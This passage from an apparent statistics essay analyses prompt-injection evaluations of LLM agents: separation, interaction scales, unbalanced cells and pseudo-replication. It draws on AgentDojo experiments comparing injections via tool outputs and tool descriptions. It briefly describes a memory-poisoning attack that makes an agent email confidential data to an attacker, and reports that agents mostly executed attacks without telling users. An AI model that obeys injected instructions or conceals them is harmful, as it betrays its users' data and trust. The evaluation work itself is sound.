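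The test also doesn't rule out other interactions. Sakib and colleagues report more variation between pairings of model and injection task than between pairings of model and channel, but neither regression includes a term for the interaction between model and injection task.

### When a cell has no successes

GPT-5.4 carried out none of the 403 attacks that reached it through tool outputs, but 107 of the 403 that reached it through tool descriptions. This is one of the clearest contrasts in the data, yet ordinary logistic regression fails on it.

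The log-odds of a zero success rate are minus infinity, so no finite coefficient fits best. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of 403 failures in a row would be 1.7%. At 0.1% it would be 67%, and at 0.01% it would be 96%. Every lower rate fits better, so the software keeps lowering the coefficient until it reaches a built-in limit. Statisticians call this separation, because the regression's variables perfectly separate some of the successes and failures.

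The coefficient then depends on where the software stopped, and the usual significance test becomes useless. This is the Wald test, which software commonly prints beside every coefficient. It divides the coefficient by its standard error and treats a result beyond about 2 as significant. If the software stops when the log-odds for GPT-5.4 through tool outputs reach −10, the difference between the channels is 9.0 with a standard error of 7.4. If it stops at −20, the difference is 19.0 with a standard error of about 1,100. The ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.02, so the difference between 0 and 107 successes is not significant by this test in either case.

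The likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem because the likelihood approaches a finite limit as the coefficient goes to infinity. Sakib and colleagues' statistic of 1036.4 can therefore be computed despite GPT-5.4's results. The chi-squared distribution is less accurate here, but the statistic is so far above the threshold that this hardly matters. An analyst studying how the channel's effect differs between settings as well as models would encounter separation more often, since 8 of the 104 combinations of model, setting and channel have no successes.

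One remedy is to fit the model with a penalty, subtracted from the log-likelihood, that discourages extreme coefficients. For a simple table, a common version has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to each cell. GPT-5.4's rate through tool outputs then becomes 0.12% instead of zero, and the odds ratio between its channels becomes about 290. The 95% interval runs from roughly 18 to 4,700, so the ratio is very uncertain, but even 18 would be a large effect.

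Another remedy is a Bayesian fit, in which the analyst specifies in advance how plausible different coefficients are, then updates this judgement with the data. *The effects of semantic similarity on Mandarin speakers' referential expressions*, a psychology paper, met the same problem when no speaker in one condition repeated the full noun phrase, which sent the ordinary estimate towards infinity. It switched to Bayesian logistic regression for that outcome. With so few successes in a cell, the result can depend noticeably on the initial judgement, so the analyst has to report that judgement.

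None of this affects the simple percentages. GPT-5.4's two attack success rates differ by 26.6 points. None of the 403 independent attempts through tool outputs succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the true success rate for that channel is about 0.7%.

### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

Logistic regression and analysis of variance also define "no interaction" differently. In logistic regression it means that the channel multiplies the odds by the same amount for every model. In analysis of variance it means that the channel adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose moving the attack to the tool description multiplies the odds by 6 for two invented models:

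| | Tool output | Tool description | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10.9% | +8.9 | × 6 |
| Model B | 50% | 85.7% | +35.7 | × 6 |

There is no interaction in log-odds, so a logistic regression would need only the main effects. But the success rate changes by 27 percentage points more for model B than for model A. In a balanced experiment with these rates, this interaction would account for 1.9% of the variance in the scores.

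Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether we compare ratios of rates or odds. Suppose a change of channel halves both models' rates, from 80% to 40% and from 20% to 10%. There is no interaction in ratios, but there is one in odds, because the first model's odds fall by a factor of 6 and the second's by a factor of 2.25.

The choice of scale matters for ordinary data too. *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* uses data on vehicle searches during police stops to calculate the search rate for Black men that would mean no interaction between race and sex. On four common scales, that rate is 9.2% if effects add up in percentage points, 12.2% if they add up on the probit scale, 13.6% for log-odds and 14.2% for the logarithm of the probability. The actual rate was 15.6%, so the interaction is positive on all four scales. If the actual rate had been 12.2%,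 the interaction would have been positive in percentage points, zero on the probit scale and negative on the other two.

Ai and Norton (2003) drew economists' attention to this problem in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. They showed that the interaction coefficient does not give the size of the interaction in probability, and that the two can even have opposite signs. In a paper with Wang, they report that a review of 72 articles in 13 economics journals found none that interpreted the coefficient correctly. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, ranks the 2003 paper as the tenth most cited economics paper of the century up to that point.

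The sign of the interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds, as two models in the AgentDojo workspace show. When the attack moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions, GPT-4o's successes fell from 14 to 7 of 70, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 7 to 1 of 70. GPT-4o's fall is slightly larger in percentage points (10.0 against 8.6), but GPT-4o-mini's is much larger in odds (a factor of 7.7 against 2.25). With so few successes, the comparison may be due to chance. But if the true rates were like these, more attempts would not settle which model responds more strongly to the channel, because the answer would still depend on the scale.

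Norton and colleagues recommend calculating the interaction on the probability scale directly from predicted probabilities. For models A and B, this is the difference between the two changes, 35.7 − 8.9 = 26.8 percentage points. In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, Greene (2010) replied to Ai and Norton that tests of such quantities are not necessarily informative, and suggested ways to examine the effects without a test. For an attack experiment with few models, a table of the rates may be enough.

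### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978) raised a related objection in *On interpretation of interactions*. Psychologists often measure how often people respond correctly to study something they cannot observe, such as the strength of a memory. Loftus argued that an interaction in response probability supports conclusions about the hidden quantity only if the researcher can say how the probability maps onto that quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) extended this argument in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* and applied it to research on forgetting and ageing. They call an interaction removable if some change of scale would eliminate it, as switching to log-odds does for models A and B.

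A crossover interaction cannot be removed by any rescaling that preserves the order of the success rates. Suppose attacks succeed more often on model A than on model B through one channel, and less often through the other. After such a rescaling, A is still higher than B in the first channel and lower in the second. The difference between A and B therefore changes sign between channels, but without an interaction it would be the same in both. The same argument applies if changing the channel raises the success rate for one model and lowers it for another.

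In the main experiment, Gemini-3-Flash's average attack success rate over the four AgentDojo settings rises from 8.8% through tool outputs to 74.6% through tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1's falls from 54.9% to 6.8%. The two models swap order between the channels, and they also differ in which channel is more effective against them. This interaction appears whether the rates are compared in percentage points, ratios or log-odds. Sakib and colleagues found that 35 of the 78 pairs of models change order between the channels. Some of these reversals may be due to chance because the models have similar rates, but the contrast between Gemini and GPT-4.1 is far too large for that.

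The interaction's share of the variance does not show whether the interaction is removable or a reversal. Two experiments could have the same share even if the order of the models reversed between attack channels in one and stayed the same in the other. The table of rates shows which happened, and this often matters more than the share when judging which model is safer.

### Logistic or linear analysis?

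*A psychology researcher asks* (2011), a question to a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a shift in psychology from analysis of variance to mixed logit models, which are logistic regressions that also allow the baseline to vary at random between people or test items. It attributes the shift mainly to a 2008 article by T. F. Jaeger, who advises researchers in the title to move away from analysis of variance "(transformation or not)". The transformations stretch the scale of proportions near 0% and 100% to make the variances more equal.

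Statistical Horizons' *In defense of logit part 1* also supports the logistic method, because linear analysis of a yes-or-no outcome tends to produce interactions that a logistic regression would not need. Suppose a change of channel raises one model's attack success rate by 36 points, from 50% to 86%. It cannot add 36 points to another model's rate of 80%, because rates stop at 100%, so the effect in percentage points has to differ between the two models. The first model's increase is an odds ratio of about 6, which is possible from any starting rate except 0% and 100%.

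Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear?*, argues instead for linear regression in experiments. He proves that it gives unbiased estimates of a treatment's effect on a yes-or-no outcome, and illustrates this with simulations and with data on 24,191 students in 56 schools. Linear coefficients are differences in probability, whereas logistic coefficients need conversion and often remain hard to understand afterwards. Gomila also considers linear regression safer when an analysis includes interactions, where defenders of logistic regression find the linear method misleading. Statistical Horizons takes a milder view elsewhere, that the better method depends on the situation and that linear regression is fine in many common cases.

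Much of this dispute disappears when an experiment tests every model on every channel. If both regressions include the full interaction and no other variables, they both predict the observed success rate for each combination of model and channel. The common objection that linear regression can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100% then no longer applies. The methods differ only when the analyst removes the interaction to test it, because they make different assumptions about what the rates would be without one.

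Linear analysis doesn't have to assume equal variances. In the four-model experiment, the changes of −50 points for GPT-4.1 and +50 points for Llama differ by 100 points. The standard error of this difference is 17.7 points, calculated by dividing each cell's variance by its 20 attempts, adding the results and taking the square root. The difference is 5.7 standard errors from zero, so the conclusion that the two changes differ doesn't depend on assuming equal variances. This method fails when successes are very rare, because the estimated standard error is unreliable, and when every attempt in the cells has the same result, as with Gemini, because the estimate is zero.

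Percentage points seem the better scale for a security evaluator who wants to know how many attacks will succeed, because they convert directly into a number of compromised runs. Logistic regression is more useful for testing whether a channel has a similar proportional effect on models with very different levels of risk, and for data with many rates near zero. If an analyst reports an interaction without its scale, readers cannot tell which question the analyst has answered.

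### Shares on the latent scale

Logistic regression can also produce a share of variance, but on a different scale. It can be interpreted as modelling an unobserved continuous quantity, called a latent variable. *Logistic regression* gives the example of a "taste for participation" that underlies a person's choice whether to take part in something. For attacks, the latent variable would be the model's susceptibility in a particular attempt, and the attack would succeed whenever this exceeded a threshold.

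The latent variable has no natural unit, so statisticians fix its residual variance by convention at π²/3, or about 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. If *V* is the variance that a factor produces in the log-odds, its latent-scale share, with no other factors in the regression, is

*V* / (*V* + π²/3).

If two channels have equal numbers of attempts and an odds ratio of 6, their log-odds lie 0.896 above and below the average. *V* is therefore 0.896² = 0.80, and the share is 0.80 / (0.80 + 3.29) = 19.6%. The next table compares this measure with eta squared for several pairs of rates.

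| Success rates | Odds ratio | Eta squared | Latent-scale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 3.1 | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| 10% and 30% | 3.9 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 2% and 10.9% | 6 | 3.3% | 19.6% |
| 50% and 85.7% | 6 | 14.6% | 19.6% |

The two measures describe different variation. Eta squared is a share of the variance in the actual scores, which includes the unavoidable variation from scoring each attempt as 0 or 1. The latent-scale share leaves that out and refers to a quantity that nobody has measured. It is less sensitive to how rare successes are, which can be an advantage. However, a latent-scale share of 19.6% in one paper and an eta squared of 14.6% in another could come from identical data. The difference becomes extreme under separation, when one cell has no successes. *V* then goes to infinity and the latent-scale share approaches 100%, whatever the rate in the other cell.

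In analysis of variance, adding a useful factor reduces the residual. In logistic regression the residual variance is fixed, so the other coefficients grow instead. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Recovering Effect Sizes from Dichotomous Variables Using Logistic Regression* points out that this happens even in a randomised trial, where the treatment is independent of every other variable.

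For example, suppose the 2% and 50% success rates through tool outputs come from a hard and an easy injection task rather than from two models. Moving the attack to the tool description multiplies the odds by 6 for each task. If an analyst pools equal numbers of attempts on both tasks, the rate rises from 26.0% to 48.3%, an odds ratio of only 2.7, and the channel's latent-scale share falls from 19.6% within each task to 6.8%. The average difference of 22.3 percentage points and the channel's eta squared are the same whether or not the analysis includes the task.

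How much this matters depends on whether the latent variable is of interest in itself. According to the statistics pages of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, Mood (2010) warned against comparing odds ratios between groups because of such latent scales, and Kuha and Mills (2018) replied that the concern is usually misplaced. In an attack experiment, the outcome is whether the money moved or the message left the inbox, and an evaluator can study it without assuming an underlying continuous susceptibility. The latent-scale share requires that assumption, so a paper that reports one needs to state the assumption and list the other variables in the regression.

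## What goes wrong when cells have unequal numbers of attempts?

Experimenters often plan the same number of attempts for every cell but don't get it. Teaching notes from Millersville University list the usual reasons: plants die, machinery breaks down, some treatments cost more than others, and experimenters collect extra data on combinations that interest them. Similarly, in an attack experiment, a server might fail during a run, an expensive model might get fewer attempts, or a team might repeat the attacks that looked promising. Unequal numbers can entangle the factors, so that readers can't tell from the data which factor caused a difference. Even when the factors stay separate, unequal numbers give some models more influence than others on every average.

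### How factors become entangled

Suppose a team makes 200 attempts on two invented models, and tests model A mostly through tool outputs and model B mostly through tool descriptions:

| Successes / attempts | Tool output | Tool description | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 / 90 (40%) | 1 / 10 (10%) | 37 / 100 (37%) |
| Model B | 4 / 10 (40%) | 9 / 90 (10%) | 13 / 100 (13%) |
| Both models | 40 / 100 (40%) | 10 / 100 (10%) | 50 / 200 (25%) |

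The two models are equally vulnerable within each channel, but model A's overall rate is almost three times model B's because the team attacked A mostly through the more dangerous channel.

The total sum of squares is 200 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5. Each model's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.12, so model alone explains 200 × 0.12² = 2.88, or 7.7% of the total. Each channel's rate differs by 0.15, so channel alone explains 200 × 0.15² = 4.5, or 12%. In a balanced design, the two factors together would explain the sum of these shares, 19.7%. Here they explain only 12%, the same as channel alone, because the model doesn't improve predictions once the channel is known.

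Unequal numbers can also hide effects. Suppose the team makes the same unequal numbers of attempts, but the success rates are 30% (outputs) and 10% (descriptions) for model A, and 50% and 30% for model B. Model B is 20 percentage points more vulnerable through either channel. Yet the overall rates are 28% for A and 32% for B, because the team attacked A, the more robust model, mostly through outputs, the more dangerous channel. Model and channel each explain 0.2% of the variance alone, but together they explain 1.9%.

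Entanglement also wastes attempts. In this design, 200 attempts measure the difference between channels, adjusted for the model, about as precisely as 72 attempts spread evenly over the four cells would. If the team had attacked A only through outputs and B only through descriptions, no number of attempts would have separated the effects of model and channel.

### Three types of sum of squares

A sum of squares can be defined as a comparison between two regressions, which are equations that predict each attempt's score. One regression contains the factor and the other does not, and the sum of squares is the reduction in squared error when the factor is added. In a balanced design the result is the same whatever else the two regressions contain. In an unbalanced design it can differ, and statistical software offers three conventions, called Types I, II and III. Navarro and Foxcroft, in *Factorial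 ANOVA 3*, recommend thinking of them as strategies for choosing which two regressions to compare:

| Term | Type I (model entered first) | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | nothing, then add model | channel, then add model | channel and interaction, then add model |
| Channel | model, then add channel | model, then add channel | model and interaction, then add channel |
| Interaction | model and channel, then add interaction | the same | the same |

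All three conventions give the same sum of squares for the interaction, provided that Type I enters it last. They can disagree only about the main effects. In the experiment with 90 and 10 attempts per cell, the shares are:

| Share of total | Type I, model first | Type I, channel first | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Channel | 4.3% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
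| Interaction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Under Type I the shares always add up to 100%, because the factor entered first receives all the variance that both factors could explain. Under Types II and III neither factor receives this shared variance. The missing 7.7% is variance that the two factors jointly explain but the data can't assign to either one. In the example with hidden effects, the shares add up to too much instead. Type II gives model and channel 1.7% each, or 3.4% in all, although together they explain only 1.9%. Hector, von Felten and Schmid (2010), in *Analysis of variance with unbalanced data*, explain that such tables need not add up because they combine a separate analysis for each term.

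Type I makes sense when the factors have a natural order. An evaluator who already knows that some injection tasks are easier than others could enter the injection task first and then see what the model adds. But there is seldom a reason to enter model and channel in one order rather than the other, and the order can change the result. In Navarro and Foxcroft's invented data on whether milk and sugar in coffee make people babble, whether the effect of milk is significant depends on which of the two enters first.

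Langsrud's *ANOVA for unbalanced data* (2003) traces what are now called Types II and III to two methods of Yates, who published on the problem in *The analysis of multiple classifications with unequal numbers in the different classes* (1934). Type II follows the marginality principle, that a regression containing an interaction should also contain the main effects that make it up. Type III breaks this rule, since one of its two regressions includes the interaction but omits a main effect. Langsrud cites Nelder and Lane's 1995 criticism that such regressions are unrealistic. For the main effect of channel to be exactly zero when there is an interaction, the channel would have to help the attacker on some models and hurt him on others by amounts that cancel exactly.

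The usual objection to Type II is that it assumes there is no interaction. Langsrud replies that this objection also relies on unrealistic regressions, and that Type II has more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect. *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data* (Smith and Cribbie, 2017) recommends Type II for main effects because, when there is no interaction, it tests meaningful hypotheses and has the most power. *Unbalanced 2 x 2 factorial designs and the interaction effect* found that Type II also had more power overall when there was an interaction, but that results varied strongly. With some unbalanced datasets, Type II tests showed main effects more often than a balanced design would have, which the paper describes as undesirable.

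Type III compares averages that weight every cell equally, however many attempts it contains. This is reasonable if the numbers of attempts are accidents of the procedure, and a tutorial from Coastal Carolina University recommends Type III for mildly unbalanced experiments. However, according to the tutorial *A3. ANOVA Types (I, II, III)*, Type III is meaningful only if the numbers that code a factor's levels add up to zero, such as −1 and +1. If the software uses 0 and 1 instead, as some programs do by default, the "main effect" of model compares the models only in the channel coded 0.

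According to the same tutorial, R's basic function for analysis of variance always produces Type I sums of squares, whereas Langsrud reports that most major statistical programs use Type III by default. Two analysts can therefore publish different tables from the same attempts just because their software has different defaults.

### Averaging over the orders of entry

To avoid choosing an order, analysts can calculate Type I shares for every possible order of the factors and average them. The results are called LMG shares, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, or Shapley shares, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, whose rule for dividing a group's winnings uses the same average. In the experiment with 90 and 10 attempts, model explains 7.7% when it enters first and nothing when it enters second, so its averaged share is 3.8%. Channel explains 12% when it enters first and 4.3% when it enters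 second, so its averaged share is 8.2%. The two shares add up to the 12% that the factors explain together.

However, averaging over orders gives model a 3.8% share even though the two models have identical rates in both channels. It splits the variance that either factor could explain without identifying which is responsible, so the share no longer measures something definite, such as how much variance the model explains once the channel is known. The number of orders also grows quickly, reaching 120 with five factors, and interactions complicate the averaging because they have to enter after their main effects. Order-averaged shares may be a useful summary when a study has many correlated factors, but they do not replace a balanced design.

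### Attempts, models or settings: what counts equally?

In the main experiment of Sakib and colleagues, each model received as many attempts through tool outputs as through tool descriptions, so model and channel are not confounded. However, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-Flash each had 403 attempts per channel, while the other eight models each had 175. The first five models therefore supply 59% of the data.

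The two groups respond to the channels in opposite ways. Attacks on the five models succeeded in 25.6% of attempts through outputs and 36.8% through descriptions. For the eight models the rates were 37.0% and 24.9%. How far these differences cancel depends on how much weight each group gets:

| What counts equally | Tool output | Tool description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 30.3% | 31.9% | +1.7 points |
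| Every model | 32.6% | 29.5% | −3.1 points |
| Every pairing of model and AgentDojo setting | 37.5% | 31.5% | −6.0 points |

The first version of the paper attributes 0.0% of the variance to the channel by counting every attempt equally. That share is 0.03% before rounding, and it rises to 0.4% if every pairing of model and setting counts equally. Both are tiny shares of the variance in single attempts, so the paper's claim that neither channel is much more dangerous overall still holds. But the more dangerous channel is tool descriptions in one calculation and tool outputs in the other. The near-perfect cancellation also depends on Gemini-3-Flash, without which the pooled rates would be 33.2% for outputs and 26.1% for descriptions.

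Types II and III weight the models differently here. Because each model has equal numbers of attempts in both channels, Type II weights the model's difference between channels by its number of attempts, and so compares success rates of 30.3% and 31.9%. Type III weights all models equally and compares 32.6% with 29.5%. If all attempts were independent, F would be 2.7 for Type II and 7.9 for Type III, against a 5% threshold of 3.8. The channel effect would not be significant under Type II, while under Type III attacks through tool outputs would succeed significantly more often. Type II generally has more power, but that is not a reason to prefer it in this study, since the two methods measure different averages.

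None of the three weightings is correct for every purpose. Weighting attempts equally describes an attack drawn at random from those the researchers ran, which is seldom the population of interest. Weighting models equally describes a typical model in the group. An evaluator who plans to deploy an agent in a bank would do better to use only the banking results, or to weight the settings by how much the agent will work in each.

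Logistic regression has the same problem. The likelihood-ratio test in the second version of the paper also sums contributions from individual attempts, so a model with 403 attempts per channel influences the result more than an equally unusual model with 175.

### Models with different mixes of tasks

The extra attempts also changed the mix of tasks. Slack accounts for 26% of the attempts on the five models and 14% of those on the eight, while the office workspace accounts for 28% on the five and 40% on the eight. Over all models and both channels, attacks succeeded in 47% of attempts in Slack but 12% in the workspace, so pooled rates make the eight models look safer than they would with the same mix of tasks as the five.

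GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B appear almost equally vulnerable through tool outputs, with pooled attack success rates of 45.1% and 44.7%. But if GPT-4.1 had faced Qwen3-32B's mix of settings, with the same attack success rate in each setting, its pooled rate would have been 55.5%. The pooled rates are close because GPT-4.1 had a larger share of its attempts in the workspace setting, where attacks rarely succeed.

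Unequal numbers of attempts have little effect on the variance shares here. In a recalculation from the published counts, model explains 6.5% of the variance when entered alone and 6.7% when entered after setting. Setting explains 8.9% alone and 9.0% after model. The shares can therefore look unaffected even when the imbalance throws off a comparison between two particular models by 10 points.

Anyone with the individual results could correct the imbalance by analysing only the 175 pairs of user task and injection task on which Sakib and colleagues tested all 13 models. This would leave a balanced design with 4,550 attempts. It would discard a third of the data, but every model would count equally and face the same tasks. The extra attempts could still improve the separate estimates for the five models.

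### Which variance is in the denominator?

Another way to give models equal influence is to discard the attempt counts and analyse 26 success rates, one for each pairing of model and channel, with the four AgentDojo settings averaged equally. Channel then accounts for 2.5% of the variation, model for 43.1% and the interaction for 54.4%. These shares are far larger than those for single attempts, but the increase can't be attributed to the new weights alone because the denominator also changed. The next table shows the effect of changing each one separately.

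| What counts equally | Share of | Channel | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | all variance in attempts | 0.03% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| Every attempt | variance between the 26 rates | 0.2% | 39.2% | 60.6% |
| Every model and setting | all variance in attempts | 0.4% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Every model and setting | variance between the 26 rates | 2.5% | 43.1% | 54.4% |

Most of the increase comes from the smaller denominator, as it did when success rates replaced single scores in the four-model experiment. Leaving out the variance within cells makes every share about six times larger. Changing the weights has a smaller and less uniform effect, lowering the interaction's share of the differences between rates from 60.6% to 54.4% and raising the channel's from 0.2% to 2.5%.

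Shares of the total variance show how well the model and channel predict the outcome of a single attempt, which is not very well. Shares of the variance between rates show how the differences among cells divide between the model, the channel and their interaction. The variance between rates seems the more relevant denominator for the claim that vulnerability depends on the pairing of model and channel, because variation between injection tasks has nothing to do with that claim. But a reader who sees only "the interaction explains 54% of the variance" would probably assume that it predicts more than half of what happens in an attack, when the comparable figure is about 9%.

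### Empty cells and invalid attempts

Some combinations of model and channel may have no attempts, for instance because a model can't use tools whose descriptions the attacker controls. In a design with two models and two channels, one empty cell makes the interaction impossible to estimate, because main effects alone can reproduce any three rates. In a larger design, each empty cell usually removes one degree of freedom from the interaction. *GLM Hypothesis Testing*, part of the software company TIBCO's documentation, warns that Type III tests lose their simple interpretation when cells are empty. The tests no longer compare equally weighted averages, and their hypotheses depend on which cells are missing.

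Software may still print a predicted rate for the empty cell by assuming no interaction, but the prediction can be very wrong. Suppose nobody in the four-model experiment had attacked Gemini through tool descriptions. The other three models' changes between channels cancel out, so a regression with only main effects would predict the same rate for Gemini through descriptions as through outputs. That prediction would be 0%, but the actual rate was 100%.

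Cells can also end up with unequal numbers of attempts because researchers discard some afterwards, such as those that end in a server error, exceed a time limit or contain a tool call that the software can't read. If some models lose more attempts than others, this can change how the models rank. Suppose that one model makes unreadable tool calls in 40 of 100 attempts and carries out the attack in 12 others, while a second model has no invalid attempts and carries out the attack in 15 of 100. The first model's success rate is 12% if invalid attempts count as failures and 20% if the team drops them. The second model's rate is 15% either way, so the first model appears safer only if invalid attempts count.

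The cause of the failure can help a team choose between the rules. A model that can't write a valid tool call in the test probably can't write one in use either, so counting the attempt as a failed attack reflects the real risk. The team should repeat an attempt that ends in a server error, because the error is unrelated to the model's susceptibility. Timeouts are harder to classify because an agent may run out of time while working on the attacker's goal or the user's. If the same attack runs through both channels, dropping it from only one also means that the two sets of tasks no longer match. Sakib and colleagues didn't face these decisions in their four-model experiment, where all 160 attempts finished without a server error.

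A cell can also be excluded because of its own results. Sakib and colleagues measured how often agents carried out an attack without mentioning it to the user, and found rates of 96.3% for successful attacks through tool outputs and 98.5% for those through tool descriptions. They excluded pairings of model and channel with fewer than five successful attacks. Judging by the counts in the main experiment, this excluded only the pairing of GPT-5.4 with tool outputs, where no attack succeeded. The rate for tool outputs therefore covers 12 models and the rate for tool descriptions covers 13, so some of the small difference between them could come from GPT-5.4.

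### What to report

Navarro and Foxcroft complain that most psychologists who publish an unbalanced analysis of variance don't give enough detail to reproduce it. For an attack experiment, the most useful detail is a table of the successes and attempts in every cell, with the number of attempts discarded and why. If the models faced different mixes of settings or injection tasks, the table should show those mixes too. Readers can then recalculate the shares of the variance with other weights, as they can from the appendix to the second version of Sakib and colleagues' paper.

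The paper should also state what gets equal weight in each average, which variance is in the denominator, and which type of sum of squares the analyst used (with the order of entry for Type I). Coastal Carolina University's tutorial tells students to name the type and never to choose one because they like its result. The safest way to do this is to fix the choice before running the attacks. If different choices lead to different conclusions, the paper can show more than one analysis. Hector and colleagues see statisticians moving towards presenting whichever regressions suit a study's aims instead of searching for a single correct table.

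Two sentences would be enough for the 13-model study: "Five models had 403 attempts per channel and eight had 175, and every attempt counts equally. Using Type II sums of squares, channel accounts for 0.03% of the variance in single attempts, model for 6.5% and their interaction for 10.1%."

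## Which attempts are independent, and do the results extend to other models and attacks?

The significance tests applied so far to the 13-model study by Sakib and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, meaning that once the model and channel are known, the result of one attempt gives no information about another. Attack experiments rarely meet this condition. Counting related observations as if they were independent, a mistake called pseudo-replication, doesn't change the success rates or variance shares, but it makes standard errors too small and F statistics too large.

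The size of the problem depends on how the attempts are grouped. Suppose they come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same group. The variance of an average is then larger than it would be with independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 160 attempts contain as much information as about 53 independent ones. If every attempt within a group has the same outcome, the correlation is 1 and the 160 attempts are equivalent to 32 independent ones.

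### Repeated runs of the same attack

The four-model experiment ran each of its four scenarios five times at temperature zero, where a model picks the most likely next piece of text at every step. If all five repetitions of each scenario ended the same way, the number of successes in a cell would be a multiple of five. Six of the eight cells have such a count, but Qwen's two cells each have 13 successes out of 20, so some of its repetitions must have ended differently.

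If every repetition were a copy, the experiment would contain only 32 separate results, and F for the interaction would fall from 29.3 to 4.6, still above the 5% threshold of 3.0. F for channel would fall from 17.6 to 2.8 and F for model from 4.2 to 0.7, and neither would be significant.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, relied much more heavily on repetition. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, which the agent saves to its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent follows the instruction and emails confidential material to the attacker. Leong tested nine models with each of six defences and with no defence. Each combination was run 40 times with the attack and 40 times without it, all at temperature zero, for a total of 5,040 runs. For nearly every combination of model and defence, the attack succeeded in either all 40 runs or none.

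Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³ for 0 successes out of 40 against 40 out of 40. But if the 40 runs in each cell are copies of one another, each cell effectively contains one run, and the p-value is 1. Leong therefore describes the intervals as measures of stability within one condition, which leave out differences between software environments.

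Those differences were large. One defence removes the agent's tool for recalling stored facts. With this defence, attacks on Qwen-3-32B succeeded in 0 of 40 runs in April (95% interval 0% to 9%), in 40 of 40 in a further study in June (91% to 100%), and in 0 of 7 when Leong repeated the test. Attack success on another model, QwQ-32B, rose from 0% without the defence to 100% with it, but this did not happen again after a restart of the software that runs the models.

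Another 40 runs in the same session would not have revealed the problem. An experimenter has to restart the software several times, or use several machines, and count each start as one observation. Leong now claims that a defence works only if two conditions hold: the attack on the undefended model succeeds again in other environments, and the defended and undefended runs look alike until the defence takes effect.

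Repeated outputs can be nearly identical at higher temperatures too. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to answer as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile and rate how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. They sampled each prompt 190 times at the models' default temperatures. The original study of human participants had used analysis of variance, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues judged it unsuitable here because the models' answers varied so little. When the variance within groups is close to zero, even a trivial difference between groups can produce a very large F statistic.

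Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead compared whole distributions of answers. This avoids dividing by a variance near zero, but the answers still concern only four situations. The 190 samples may well be independent draws from a model's possible answers to one prompt, which would make them valid evidence about that prompt. They are pseudo-replicates when used to support a claim about situations in general.

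### Attempts that share a task

In the main experiment of Sakib and colleagues, the attempts are different test cases, but many of them share a user task or an injection task. The number of attempts in each setting shows roughly how many. The counts fit a design in which every chosen user task meets every injection task:

| Setting | Injection tasks | User tasks, five models | User tasks, eight models |
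|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Slack | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| Travel | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Workspace | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 51 | 20 |

The products add up to 403 attempts per channel for the five models with more data and 175 for the other eight.

Attempts that share an injection task often end the same way because some of the attacker's goals are easier to achieve than others, or because a model recognises some as harmful. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the bank succeeded in 20 of 45 attempts through tool outputs and 5 of 45 through tool descriptions. Both numbers are multiples of five, as they would be if four injection tasks always worked through outputs and one always worked through descriptions, whichever of the five user tasks the agent was doing. This may be a coincidence, but if the result did depend only on the injection task, the 45 attempts through outputs provide only nine independent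 results, and the standard error of their 44% success rate is 17 percentage points instead of 7.

Attempts can also be grouped by user task, and these groups cut across the first set. If the agent never calls the attacker-controlled tool during a user task, every attack through that tool's output fails on that task, whatever the injection task.

This dependence inflates the likelihood-ratio statistic of 1036.4 for the interaction between model and channel. Dividing the statistic by the design effect roughly corrects for this. The largest groups of attempts with the same model, channel and injection task contain 21 attempts, so 21 would be an extreme assumption for the overall design effect. Even then, the statistic would be about 49, more than twice the 5% threshold. This correction ignores the grouping by user task, but the evidence for an interaction among these 13 models seems strong enough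 to remain after accounting for that grouping.

### The same task through both channels

Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. Sakib and colleagues ran each pair of user task and injection task through both channels, so a hard pair lowers the success rate in both and its difficulty largely cancels when they are compared. Of *n* task pairs, let *s* be the share on which the two channels give different results, and *d* the difference between their success rates. The standard error of the difference is then

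√((*s* − *d*²) / *n*).

The more often the two channels succeed on the same tasks, the smaller *s* becomes and the more precise the comparison.

For Qwen3-32B, 180 of 403 attacks succeeded through tool outputs and 189 through tool descriptions, a difference of 2.2 points. Ignoring the pairing gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Based on the counts in the four settings, the correct standard error could be as low as 1.7 points, if the successes overlapped as much as possible, or as high as 3.9, if they overlapped as little as possible. Pairing can therefore also reduce precision when attacks tend to work through one channel on the tasks where they fail through the other. Success rates alone don't show which happened, so a paper needs to report how many task pairs succeeded in both channels, in only one and in neither.

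### Are these models the whole question, or a sample?

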